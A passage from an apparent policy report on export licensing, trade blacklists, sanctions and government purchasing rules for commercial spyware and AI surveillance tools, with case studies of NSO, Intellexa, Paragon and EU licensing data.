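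SIPRI found only one American company among 43 that make spyware, so the delay probably had little direct effect on supply. Korzak points to political harm, because the argument about cybersecurity overshadowed the original concern about human rights in the United States for several years.

Israel and China are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and commentators often name this as its main weakness. SIPRI counts 43 spyware companies, 18 of them in non-member countries, including 11 in Israel and two in China. But the 16 non-member companies outside China are all in Israel, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which have adopted the Wassenaar control list nationally. On paper, the list applies to 41 of the 43 companies. The count probably misses some Chinese and Russian firms, and Korzak notes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are weaker than those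 Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. Even so, gaps in membership can't explain most of the abuse, because most known vendors already needed a government's permission to export.

The Wassenaar Arrangement gives governments little help in deciding when to deny an export license. Its guidance on conventional weapons recommends considering whether the buyer will violate human rights, but there is no equivalent for dual-use items. Adding new items to its control lists has also become harder since Russia, a member with a veto, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

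### Israel's Defence Ministry

Israeli vendors need the Defence Ministry's approval for each sale abroad, and its decisions have served Israel's foreign policy. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel in important United Nations votes after obtaining Pegasus, though the timing does not prove that the votes were part of a deal. The newspaper also reported that Israel had blocked sales to Ukraine and Estonia for fear of angering Russia, but according to the Pegasus Project's sources, Israeli officials encouraged the sale to Saudi Arabia.

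In November 2021, after the Pegasus Project and NSO's addition to the American Entity List, Israel's defense ministry cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, Calcalist reported. Over the next year and a half, several Israeli spyware operations, including Quadream, shrank or closed. Their decline is the best sign that a licensing authority can damage vendors quickly, although American pressure was also hurting these companies.

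### The EU's 2021 regulation

The EU set out to do more for human rights than Wassenaar does. Its revised dual-use export regulation, in force since September 2021, has special rules for "cyber-surveillance items", defined as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

Member states issue the licences. They must take into account the EU's common rules on arms exports, under which governments refuse a licence when there is a clear risk of internal repression. But an official can take that risk into account, judge it acceptable and still approve the sale. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), the most detailed study of how the regulation works in practice, lists this among its main criticisms of the text.

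The catch-all clause, Article 5, applies when an unlisted cyber-surveillance item may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, and an exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must inform the authority. But the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 only recommend looking for warning signs, and a company that finds one may lose a sale. Germany's export authority has warned that deliberately looking away may count as knowledge. By September 2025, Bromley and Maletta had found no report of an authority or an exporter triggering the clause. Only five member states had used a related power to require licences for unlisted surveillance items.

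The regulation also requires an annual public report on applications for cyber-surveillance items, their destinations and the decisions on them. In January 2024 the Commission published guidelines under which each member state fills in four spreadsheets. These cover applications by type of item, applications by destination, the total number of approvals, and the total number and value of refusals, but they don't show which items were requested for which destinations.

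Suppose a country receives one application to export spyware and one to export a system for intercepting phone calls. One is for a democracy and the other for an autocracy, and officials approve one and refuse one. The spreadsheets would contain only those totals, which fit four different outcomes:

| Spyware application | Interception application | What the autocracy received |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, approved | Autocracy, refused | Nothing |
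| Democracy, refused | Autocracy, approved | Interception system |
| Autocracy, approved | Democracy, refused | Spyware |
| Autocracy, refused | Democracy, approved | Nothing |

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), all the member states together received 320 applications in 2024, approved 293 and refused 13. These combined figures don't show whether the worst buyers were among the 13 refused.

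The Commission told Human Rights Watch that only a few companies exported such items when it wrote the guidelines, so more detailed figures could have identified them. That worry is reasonable in a country with a single vendor, but Switzerland, where SIPRI counted only six companies making surveillance tools of any kind, publishes enough detail to identify both approvals and refusals for these tools. Britain does so for approvals. Human Rights Watch also notes that the regulation does not require company or product names.

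### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch asked the licensing authorities of all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven countries supplied it: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them in Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no exports of this kind. Authorities refused 11 of the remaining 12 requests, and France did not answer. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, all among Europe's largest exporters, provided no data.

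Several authorities withheld data, citing trade secrets, security or foreign relations, although the spreadsheets that Human Rights Watch obtained contain only numbers and two-letter country codes. The Netherlands refused even though one of its ministries had already published a version of the data. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities asked the Commission how to reply and copied its suggested wording almost exactly in their refusals. The Commission also refused a direct request, arguing that the data were confidential, concerned decisions still in progress and had been sent through an encrypted system.

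According to Bulgaria's figures on approved licences, the country licensed the export of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. A year earlier, the Pegasus Project had named the Azerbaijani journalist Sevinj Vaqifqizi as a target. Between 2020 and 2023, Bulgaria also approved exports of surveillance technology to Mexico, Morocco, Serbia, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Bulgaria is home to Circles, an NSO affiliate that reportedly sells a system for tracking phones and intercepting calls. Human Rights Watch has no evidence that Circles supplied Azerbaijan, because the data do not identify exporters. Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the Azerbaijani licences, citing commercial secrecy.

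Poland exported interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The spreadsheets unintentionally revealed this because Poland had applications for only one type of item and refused none. The Polish ministry answered that several agencies assess human rights risks and had identified none in this case. That is hard to reconcile with the public record. Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch, and Carine Kanimba had learned in 2021 that the spyware was on her phone.

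Sweden supplied one of the four spreadsheets for each year, and its licensing authority said that it withholds the rest from the Commission too, "due to secrecy reasons". But trade data show that the Swedish company MSAB, which makes tools for extracting data from locked phones, has exported them to India every year since 2023. The authority said the controls may not cover these devices, because the Commission's guidelines exclude tools that are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Police who connect a confiscated phone to an extraction device aren't working covertly, although the owner may never learn what they copied. The same exception may explain why member states reported only two applications for forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, when at least 15 companies in the EU supplied them.

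No published evidence connects any of these exports to a particular victim, and the seven countries that answered may not be typical. But the data do show that European officials have approved listed surveillance tools for governments with documented records of spying on their critics. *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* (Halim, 2026) similarly concludes that weak EU controls leave the trade with the Middle East and North Africa largely unchecked.

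The EU now has a chance to change the rules, because the European Commission (2026) announced in June that it had begun evaluating the whole regulation, including the catch-all clause. It took public comments from 23 July to 15 October. Human Rights Watch wants member states to publish the exporter, end-user, destination, value and decision for every application, with reasons for each decision. The Commission designed the reporting system it is now assessing. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* quotes a spokesperson who responded to the criticism by saying that the Commission "attaches great importance" to cyber-surveillance items.

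### How vendors move

A vendor that expects to be refused an export licence can apply from another country. FinFisher reportedly moved its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar after the controls on intrusion software took effect. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites Quadream, which set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market after Israeli export controls restricted it.

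Vendors can look for a more lenient licensing authority within the EU. The main surveillance items on the EU's list can move between member states without a licence, so a company in a strict country could transfer software to a subsidiary in a lenient one and apply there. Outsiders struggle to tell which country is responsible. In 2019 NSO's owner, the investment firm Novalpina Capital, said NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it. Greece later admitted it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar.

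Moving has drawbacks, however. Bromley and Maletta report that other companies accepted the new controls and stayed where they were. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in the controls, because a company licensed by its government may also get that government's political and economic support. The decline of the Israeli firms after 2021 also suggests that many vendors could not easily continue from another country. Their engineers lived in Israel, and few people elsewhere had the same skills. An AI profiling company, which depends less on rare skills, could move more easily.

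### Whether licensing could reach AI tools

The Commission's October 2024 guidelines name facial and emotion recognition, location tracking devices and video surveillance as unlisted technologies that may call for vigilance under the catch-all clause. An exporter could still argue that these technologies fall outside the definition. Bromley and Maletta class facial recognition and social media analysis as tools of overt surveillance, which most governments have been unwilling to control. The Commission wanted to extend controls to biometric tools in 2016, but industry and some member states resisted. In July 2024, the United States proposed requiring a licence for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

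People walking past a visible camera in a public square do not know whether software has matched their faces with police records. People also do not know whether S2T's platform has sorted their public posts by location and political leaning. If the EU treats hidden analysis as covert surveillance, even when the data are public, the clause could apply to a company that exports such a platform from the EU, though the authority would still have to know about the sale.

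Developers design general-purpose language models for writing, programming and answering questions, so the models are not "specially designed" for surveillance in any ordinary sense. If a phone extraction device can fall outside the definition on this ground, so can a chatbot. An agency might adapt an open-weight model to search for dissidents, but it would do so in its own country after downloading the model, so the adaptation would involve no export. The developer of an open-weight model also could not complete a licence application, because it would have no purchaser, end-user or intended use to list.

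Governments have also not settled how export rules apply to software that customers use through the cloud. When an official sends posts to a company's servers abroad and receives a dossier in return, the model never leaves the company's computers. Bromley and Maletta found signs that some vendors already supply surveillance tools this way. The EU is preparing common guidelines on electronic transfers, which Bromley and Maletta expect to address cloud computing.

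If governments treated giving a foreign customer access to an AI model as an export, officials could not examine every account. EU member states handled 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2024, while a large AI company has millions of foreign accounts. Governments could instead give the company a general licence on condition that it identifies government customers, refuses certain uses and reports abuse. Officials would then scrutinise what AI companies now do voluntarily, but the rule would not stop a customer who lies about who they are.

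A rule that relies on what the exporter knows would also favour companies that don't look for misuse. Anthropic does look, so it might learn of repression that it would have to report. A competitor that never looked would have nothing to report unless authorities adopted something like the German view of wilful ignorance.

Licensing could work better for the outside help that operators still need. In 2015 Germany began requiring licences for technical support of surveillance tools already exported. A similar rule for AI could cover adapting a model to police records, training officers and supplying new data. A consultant who installs a platform like Lakana 360 provides a service to one known government, which a licensing official can assess. An authority could also cut off Webloc's customers by withdrawing the licence for its location data.

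### The American restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a directive restricting access to Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended access to comply and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. The department wanted to keep rival states such as China from using the models, and protecting dissidents was not one of its aims. The restrictions ended too soon to show whether export controls on a hosted model would work.

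The Atlantic Council argues that controls based on countries and named companies will fail for AI as they failed for spyware, because corporate structures change faster than the rules. It cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are all on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but current export law does not restrict their subsidiaries' access to AI. The Atlantic Council recommends regulating whole networks of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking executives who reappear at new companies.

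The comparison is imperfect because spyware vendors moved to keep selling, whereas in the Singaporean cases the customers bought through a different company. Bangladesh is a closer precedent, since it acquired Israeli technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. The recommendation still holds because a check on the real end-user would cover both kinds of evasion.

Controls by country have further weaknesses as a way to protect dissidents. Anthropic already limits access to its models in China and Hong Kong, yet several operators in its reports appeared to work for Chinese agencies. Operators whom a provider did exclude could switch to Chinese open-weight models. A rule strict enough to block every official in a country from using a model would probably also block the journalists and activists there.

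Advanced chips are easier to control than models because they are physical goods and only a few companies make the best ones. The EU added some of them to its control list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). But the Geedge case suggested that a chip shortage would hinder a state in analysing its whole population more than in profiling critics it already watches.

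### Bad design or lack of will

The products exported to Azerbaijan and Rwanda were on the control list, the companies applied for licences, and officials had the power to refuse them. Officials' unwillingness to use that power explains these exports better than bad design of the law does. Israel's decisions also support this explanation, since its Defence Ministry had the same power to refuse a sale to Saudi Arabia as it had to refuse one to Ukraine.

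Refusals in the EU have also become rarer. According to figures collected by Bromley and Maletta, member states refused 81 exports of surveillance tools in 2019 and licensed 44, a refusal rate of about 65%. In 2024 the rate was about 4%, even though a new regulation meant to strengthen protection for human rights had replaced the old one. More lenient licensing may not explain the whole drop, because the control list now covers more types of item, the countries that report vary from year to year, and companies may have stopped applying for destinations where they expect a refusal. The published data don't link refusals to destinations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

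Badly designed licensing rules make it easier for governments without the will to refuse sales to keep approving them. An official who refuses a licence may face an angry company and a lawsuit, while one who approves a sale to a repressive government faces little criticism if the public can't find out. Publishing each decision with its item and destination would be a simple reform, and it would also show whether secrecy is part of the problem. If approvals for governments like Azerbaijan's fell after publication, secrecy had been protecting them. If they continued, stricter criteria would be needed, such as a duty to refuse listed surveillance tools to any agency with a documented record of using them on journalists or opposition politicians.

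For AI tools, the more immediate obstacle is the design of the licensing rules. Even a determined official at a European licensing authority has no application to refuse when a foreign police force downloads a model, and no clear rule to apply when it opens an account to use one. Officials could use licensing to control finished profiling products, facial recognition systems, data feeds and technical support, provided that governments first define these as surveillance items. Even then, a European rule would not restrict exports from China, which had the most export deals in Beraja and colleagues' data on surveillance AI.

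## Trade blacklists, sanctions and visa bans

The strictness of export licensing depends on the government that issues the licences, and Israel approved many of the Pegasus sales that later caused scandals. The United States can act against a foreign vendor without the consent of the vendor's government. Its Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, Treasury sanctions cut a company off from dollars and banks, and visa bans keep individuals out of the country. The United States has used all three against the spyware trade since 2021 and has already lifted some of the sanctions.

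### What each measure stops

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, because governments had used their spyware on officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), suppliers need a licence to send either company any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, and officials refuse applications by default.

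Trade blacklisting doesn't freeze a company's money or stop it from selling. NSO co-founder Omri Lavie told an Israeli podcast that the blacklist "sounds much more dramatic to me than it actually is" and that a listed company can still do business in the United States, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group allegedly pushes for comeback under Trump administration*.

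Suppliers have more reason to worry, and few would risk a large penalty for an order from a spyware vendor. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports. The company had moved some assembly to South Korea to avoid losing business after the department listed one of its customers.

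Treasury sanctions go further. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024), Americans must freeze any of the targets' property they hold, and may not pay them, sell to them or provide them with services. The same rules automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. Foreign banks that deal with the targets also risk penalties. Because dollar payments usually pass through American banks, sanctions can hurt even a company with no American customers.

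Visa restrictions apply to people and do not restrict their companies' money. In February 2024, the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners involved in the misuse of commercial spyware (Madhani and Bajak 2024, *Biden administration is rolling out policy to restrict visas*).

| Date | Measure | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Entity List | NSO, Candiru, and a Russian and a Singaporean company that traded in hacking tools |
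| July 2023 | Entity List | Four Intellexa companies, including Cytrox |
| March 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies |
| April 2024 | Visa restrictions | 13 people |
| September 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Five more people and the Aliada Group |
| December 2025 | Treasury lifts sanctions | Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz |

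There is little evidence that the visa bans changed anyone's behaviour, and no published evidence that anyone left the trade because of one. Security Affairs' *U.S. Gov imposed Visa restrictions on 13 individuals* notes that the State Department did not name the 13 people. A bank or business partner therefore could not use the list to avoid them. Nextgov's *State Department to levy visa restrictions on spyware abusers* (2024) reports that it was unclear whether the policy would affect Israeli developers, who ordinarily need no visa for a short visit. A ban may still matter to an engineer who hopes to work in California or to an executive with family in New York.

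### NSO after the listing

NSO was already financially vulnerable when the Commerce Department listed it. Its revenue was about $243 million in 2020, roughly the same as two years earlier, and it owed about $500 million, largely from a 2019 buyout that had valued it at around $1 billion. Less than three weeks after the listing, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO and warned that it might default.

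The company then struggled to find a buyer. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris negotiated to take over NSO's technology but withdrew after White House officials objected, The New York Times reported. NSO's lenders foreclosed, and Lavie emerged as the majority owner in 2023. NSO executives testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024 and was spending about $10 million a month. Those figures imply revenue of roughly $108 million in 2024, less than half the 2020 level. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had taken control and invested tens of millions of dollars in the company, which was once worth a billion.

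The listing was only one cause of this damage. The Pegasus Project had exposed NSO's customers four months earlier, and in the same month as the listing Israel sharply cut the number of countries its cyber companies could sell to. Israel's decision probably cost NSO more sales than the listing did directly, because it removed whole countries from the market, while the listing only restricted supplies. But Israel was under American pressure at the time, so part of that loss was probably an indirect effect of the listing. NSO's debt made the damage worse, because a vendor without debt could have waited for the scandal to pass.

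NSO became poorer and lost customers, but five years after the listing its remaining customers could still use Pegasus to break into their critics' phones. NSO's executives testified that it spent $59 million on research in 2024, up from $52 million in 2023. In 2026 the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector was infected with Pegasus through a zero-click attack, the kind that is hardest to develop. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that this was the second Pegasus infection researchers had confirmed in Serbia that year. In September the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, had described a wave of attacks on 14 people, including a member of parliament, with Pegasus and a new version of NoviSpy, another spyware program.

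### The campaign to get off the list

NSO has spent heavily trying to reverse the listing. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, puts its lobbying fees at $7.6 million or more between 2020 and 2024 and at least $190,000 in 2025. The company has reportedly hired more than fifteen lobbying, law and public relations firms since 2018. It tried to have the listing raised at a meeting between President Biden and Israel's prime minister in July 2022. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state, arguing that the attack showed the need for cyber intelligence. Both efforts failed, and the Trump administration's National Security Council turned NSO's lobbyists away in May 2025.

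To get off the list, a company applies to a committee of officials from several departments and has to show that it has stopped the conduct that led to the listing, according to DAWN's *U.S. Commerce Department Do Not Remove Israeli NSO Group from Blacklist*. The Commerce Department estimates that an application takes 15 hours to prepare. NSO's difficulty is proving that it has stopped, since new Pegasus victims keep appearing. Candiru, now called Saito Tech, also retained a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to get it removed from the list and to obtain goods under American export controls, Tech Policy Press' *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* reports. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if the restriction were as harmless as Lavie described.

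NSO's new owners have brought political connections. The film producer Robert Simonds leads the investor group, and in November 2025 NSO announced that its chairman would be David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel and, before that, his bankruptcy lawyer. Friedman has said he will use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers. Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies. NSO would probably have to move its business to the United States as well, since the listed company is in Israel and would still be foreign under an American owner.

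NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to SpyLedger (2026), a database of surveillance companies, and was not under Treasury sanctions. Miller & Chevalier found that the Commerce Department neither added nor removed any company in the first half of that year.

### Intellexa after the sanctions

The United States treated Intellexa more harshly than NSO. In March 2024, Intellexa became the first spyware organisation the Treasury had sanctioned, according to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024). American officials said the group kept selling afterwards, and by September researchers had found signs of likely new customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*.

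The Treasury then sanctioned five more people, including Panagiota Karaoli, a Cyprus-based specialist in setting up companies. It also sanctioned the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company that allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions. An official told CyberScoop that the government would hold vendors to account whatever "shell games" they played.

Recorded Future later found that use of Predator appeared to have slowed in 2025. Operators were still using it in Iraq and probably Pakistan, and a group of servers linked to Mozambique stayed active until at least late June. Recorded Future could not tell how much of the slowdown was real, because Intellexa had changed how it named its internet domains and might have become harder to find. Intermediaries also kept the business supplied. Recorded Future identified apparent importers in Kazakhstan and the Philippines,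 but the Treasury's two rounds of sanctions did not cover them. The companies those sanctions named were all in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and the British Virgin Islands.

NSO faced the weaker measure on paper but suffered more visibly, probably because of differences between the companies. NSO had one name, large loans and a single licensing authority, which also tightened its rules. Intellexa was a marketing name for companies in several countries, and its finances are mostly unknown, so it may have lost more than outsiders can see. European governments did little to help the US sanctions work. In ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*, Sophie in 't Veld, the lawmaker who drafted the report of a European Parliament inquiry into spyware, accuses them of giving Intellexa tax breaks, contracts and export licences. EU sanctions would have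 frozen assets in the countries where much of the group was based.

### The delistings

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou, Gambazzi and Harpaz. Dilian, three other people and all six companies remained under sanctions. The department gave no reason in its notice, but later said that it had acted on a petition through its normal procedure and that each of the three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium", as Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2026) reports.

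If the three really did leave, the sanctions worked as intended. In its 2024 announcement, the Treasury said the sanctions were meant to change behaviour, not to punish, and people have less reason to quit a sanctioned company if quitting doesn't end the sanctions. But the Treasury published no evidence that the three had left. The Biden administration had described Gambazzi as in effect the owner of Thalestris and Intellexa Limited, according to CyberScoop. If he gave up those companies, somebody else presumably has them now, and the public doesn't know who.

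Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said the public deserved to see the evidence, and warned that hasty removals could lead others to think that attacking Americans has few consequences. In February 2026 five Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the Treasury and State Departments to brief Congress (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Warren, Colleagues Press Treasury and State to Explain Lifting of Sanctions*, 2026).

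That same month an Athens court convicted Hamou, Dilian and two others over illegal wiretapping in Greece, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). The four remain free while they appeal. The Treasury may still have been right to remove Hamou from the sanctions list, because the surveillance took place in 2020 and 2021 and she could have left Intellexa since. But it removed her two months before the verdict, while the court was still weighing her part in the affair, and the government would have lost nothing by waiting.

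### Blacklisted AI surveillance companies

The United States put AI surveillance companies on the Entity List before it added NSO. In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. They included Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, which develops facial recognition.

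Hikvision's revenue kept growing after it was blacklisted, rising 60% from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Its net profit was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019, at about 12 billion yuan, so the company may have paid more for parts or faced tougher competition. SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.8 billion in 2024. The blacklisting is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall, which began three years later, when lockdowns and strained local budgets were reducing Chinese cities' spending on surveillance systems.

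These figures show that the listing didn't cripple either company as the events of 2021 crippled NSO, though not what either would have earned without it. Both sold mostly within China, to customers who had no reason to care about an American blacklist, and neither had a licensing authority at home that would also restrict its sales. Governments that want to use the Entity List against a vendor should therefore first check where its customers are.

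A listing also applies only to the organisations it names. The 2019 decision named Beijing SenseTime, one company in a larger group, so the listing itself did not stop an American supplier from selling to the others. In September 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended listings to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations, as the Treasury already does. Less than two months later it suspended the rule because of trade negotiations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

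Even if it were in force, the rule would extend to subsidiaries of listed companies but not to their parents. When the department listed four Intellexa companies in 2023, it left out Thalestris, an Irish holding company in the group that held the distribution rights to Predator. The rule would not have covered Thalestris unless listed companies owned at least half of it, and the Treasury had to sanction it separately the following March. A vendor could also avoid the rule by selling slightly more than half of a subsidiary to a friendly investor.

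Trade diplomacy has affected new listings too. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration delayed listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of officials had approved the additions. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries.

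### Which measure suits AI targeting tools

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software for its next model, but would not affect the models it has already released, including the one that Chinese police teams reportedly tried out. The list is better suited to a company that sells facial recognition systems and needs a steady supply of American components, though Hikvision's results suggest that even such a company can find substitutes if it has time and a large home market.

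Treasury sanctions could do more against vendors that rely on hosted models, because they ban services as well as goods. Anthropic used its own rules to remove the account it connected to S2T, but the vendor could have opened another with a competitor. If the Treasury sanctioned S2T, every American AI company, cloud company and data seller would have to refuse it. The vendor could switch to an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would still need a bank, and customers outside the United States might hesitate to pay it. NSO's lenders and buyers responded to the same pressures.

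Sanctions need a named target, which is a problem when an agency builds its own tool. Sanctioning the consultant behind Lakana 360 might deter other engineers who want to work abroad or keep a dollar account, but it would not shut down the platform in Mali. The Treasury could sanction the intelligence service itself, but that would mean confronting a government, and the fate of the affiliates rule suggests that the sanctions would last only until Washington wanted something else from that government.

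## Rules on what governments may buy and use

Export licences, blacklists and sanctions act on vendors, but governments can also restrict their own purchases without anyone else's consent. Spyware vendors say they sell only to governments, so a vendor that loses an agency's business can't replace it with private buyers. Korzak quotes the view that the industry might not exist without well-funded government contracts. A rich government can also influence sales to other customers, because a vendor may drop them to win its business.

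Private firms may soon hack lawfully as well. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 directs the creation of a private-sector hacking programme (Chertoff 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). Rules for government buyers will therefore have to cover contractors too.

### The American order of March 2023

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware on targets if they determine that the spyware poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Agencies also may not ask a third party to use such spyware for them.

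A product can fail the security test if a foreign government has used it to break into American officials' devices. It can fail the improper-use test if a foreign government has used any of the same vendor's spyware to collect information on activists, journalists or dissidents in order to intimidate them or curb dissent. It can also fail if the vendor sells to governments that the State Department's annual human rights reports credibly describe as systematically repressive. A vendor's other customers can therefore affect whether American agencies may use its products. An agency must also consider whether the vendor has reduced the risk, for instance by cancelling contracts with abusive customers.

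Paragon presents itself as meeting this standard. According to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*, Paragon told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that it sells only to a list of agencies it has vetted for their commitment to democracy and human rights. In June 2025 it said it had ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies because they declined its help in finding out whether anyone had used its spyware, Graphite, on a journalist. Paragon says it has had these standards from the outset, so the order may have rewarded a strategy the company had already chosen.

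NSO wants American customers too. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) quotes a legal filing in which NSO called it "reasonably foreseeable" that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus. American ownership would not change the company's record of customers who hacked journalists and embassy workers, though an agency could give NSO credit for cutting some of them off.

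A vendor will do more to qualify if it expects more business in return. ICE's contract with Paragon was worth $2 million, less than a quarter of what Poland's anti-corruption bureau paid for Pegasus. A vendor would be unlikely to stop selling to several governments for one contract of that size, but it might do so for a chance to supply the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the intelligence agencies as well.

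Before an agency uses a product, one of six senior officials, such as the secretary of homeland security or the director of the CIA, must certify that it passes both tests. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait seven days, unless the adviser clears the product sooner. The prohibition does not apply to testing, research or the development of countermeasures, so the FBI's trial of Pegasus in 2020 and 2021 might still be legal today. The six officials can also waive the prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative.

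The order does not address spyware the government makes itself or mention state and local police, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023). It also covers only remote access, which leaves out phone forensics tools. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reported in September 2026 that ICE had set aside $96 million for such tools from Cellebrite, 48 times the value of the Paragon contract.

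A less obvious gap in the order is that only foreign misuse counts against a product. If an American agency used spyware to intimidate protesters, it would probably be breaking other laws, but the order would give no agency a reason to stop buying the product.

### Paragon's contract with ICE

ICE signed the contract on 27 September 2024. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, it covered a complete system, with hardware, maintenance and training. The Biden administration halted work in October, one week after news of the contract broke, according to the campaign group Access Now. Officials wanted to check whether the purchase complied with the executive order. The timing suggests that press coverage prompted the check more than the order's own procedures did.

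While the contract was on hold, AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. WhatsApp then found that operators had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite. The Trump administration nevertheless revived the contract in August 2025. An American owner may ease worries about foreign control of the vendor, but the order also covers which governments have used the product and on whom. ICE could have cited Paragon's break with Italy in the company's favour.

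ICE closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. On 1 April, it acknowledged that it had approved a spyware tool. ICE (2026) told Representative Summer Lee in a letter that its investigative arm would use the tool against foreign terrorist organisations, particularly fentanyl traffickers. Todd Lyons, the acting director, did not name the tool. Access Now reads the letter as confirming that ICE has used Paragon's spyware in drug cases, which goes further than Lyons wrote.

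Lyons also wrote that he had certified the tool under the order, but the head of ICE is not one of the six officials who may do so. In his department the duty belongs to the secretary of homeland security, who may not delegate it. Lyons did not mention a certification by the secretary, so either the secretary made one and he left it out, or ICE did not follow the order.

The Department of Homeland Security told NPR in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner (*DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party, or whether ICE used another vendor. In the lawsuit over the contract, ICE found 673 potentially relevant pages and had handed over 77 of them, heavily redacted, by June.

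Congress has learned little more. In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC), asked ICE for the reports that the order requires. He complained that staff had received no substantive reply to requests going back to December 2025 (HSGAC, 2026). Lawmakers may now find it harder to get information from the vendor instead. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* that a November directive lets agencies suspend or debar contractors that don't comply.

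The 2023 order still appears to be in force. The Trump administration has not announced that it revoked the order, and both Lyons and Peters treated it as binding. However, any president can revoke it without Congress, and an administration that wants to ignore it hardly needs to revoke it, because the reports go to the president's own adviser and are not made public.

### Spyware in European democracies

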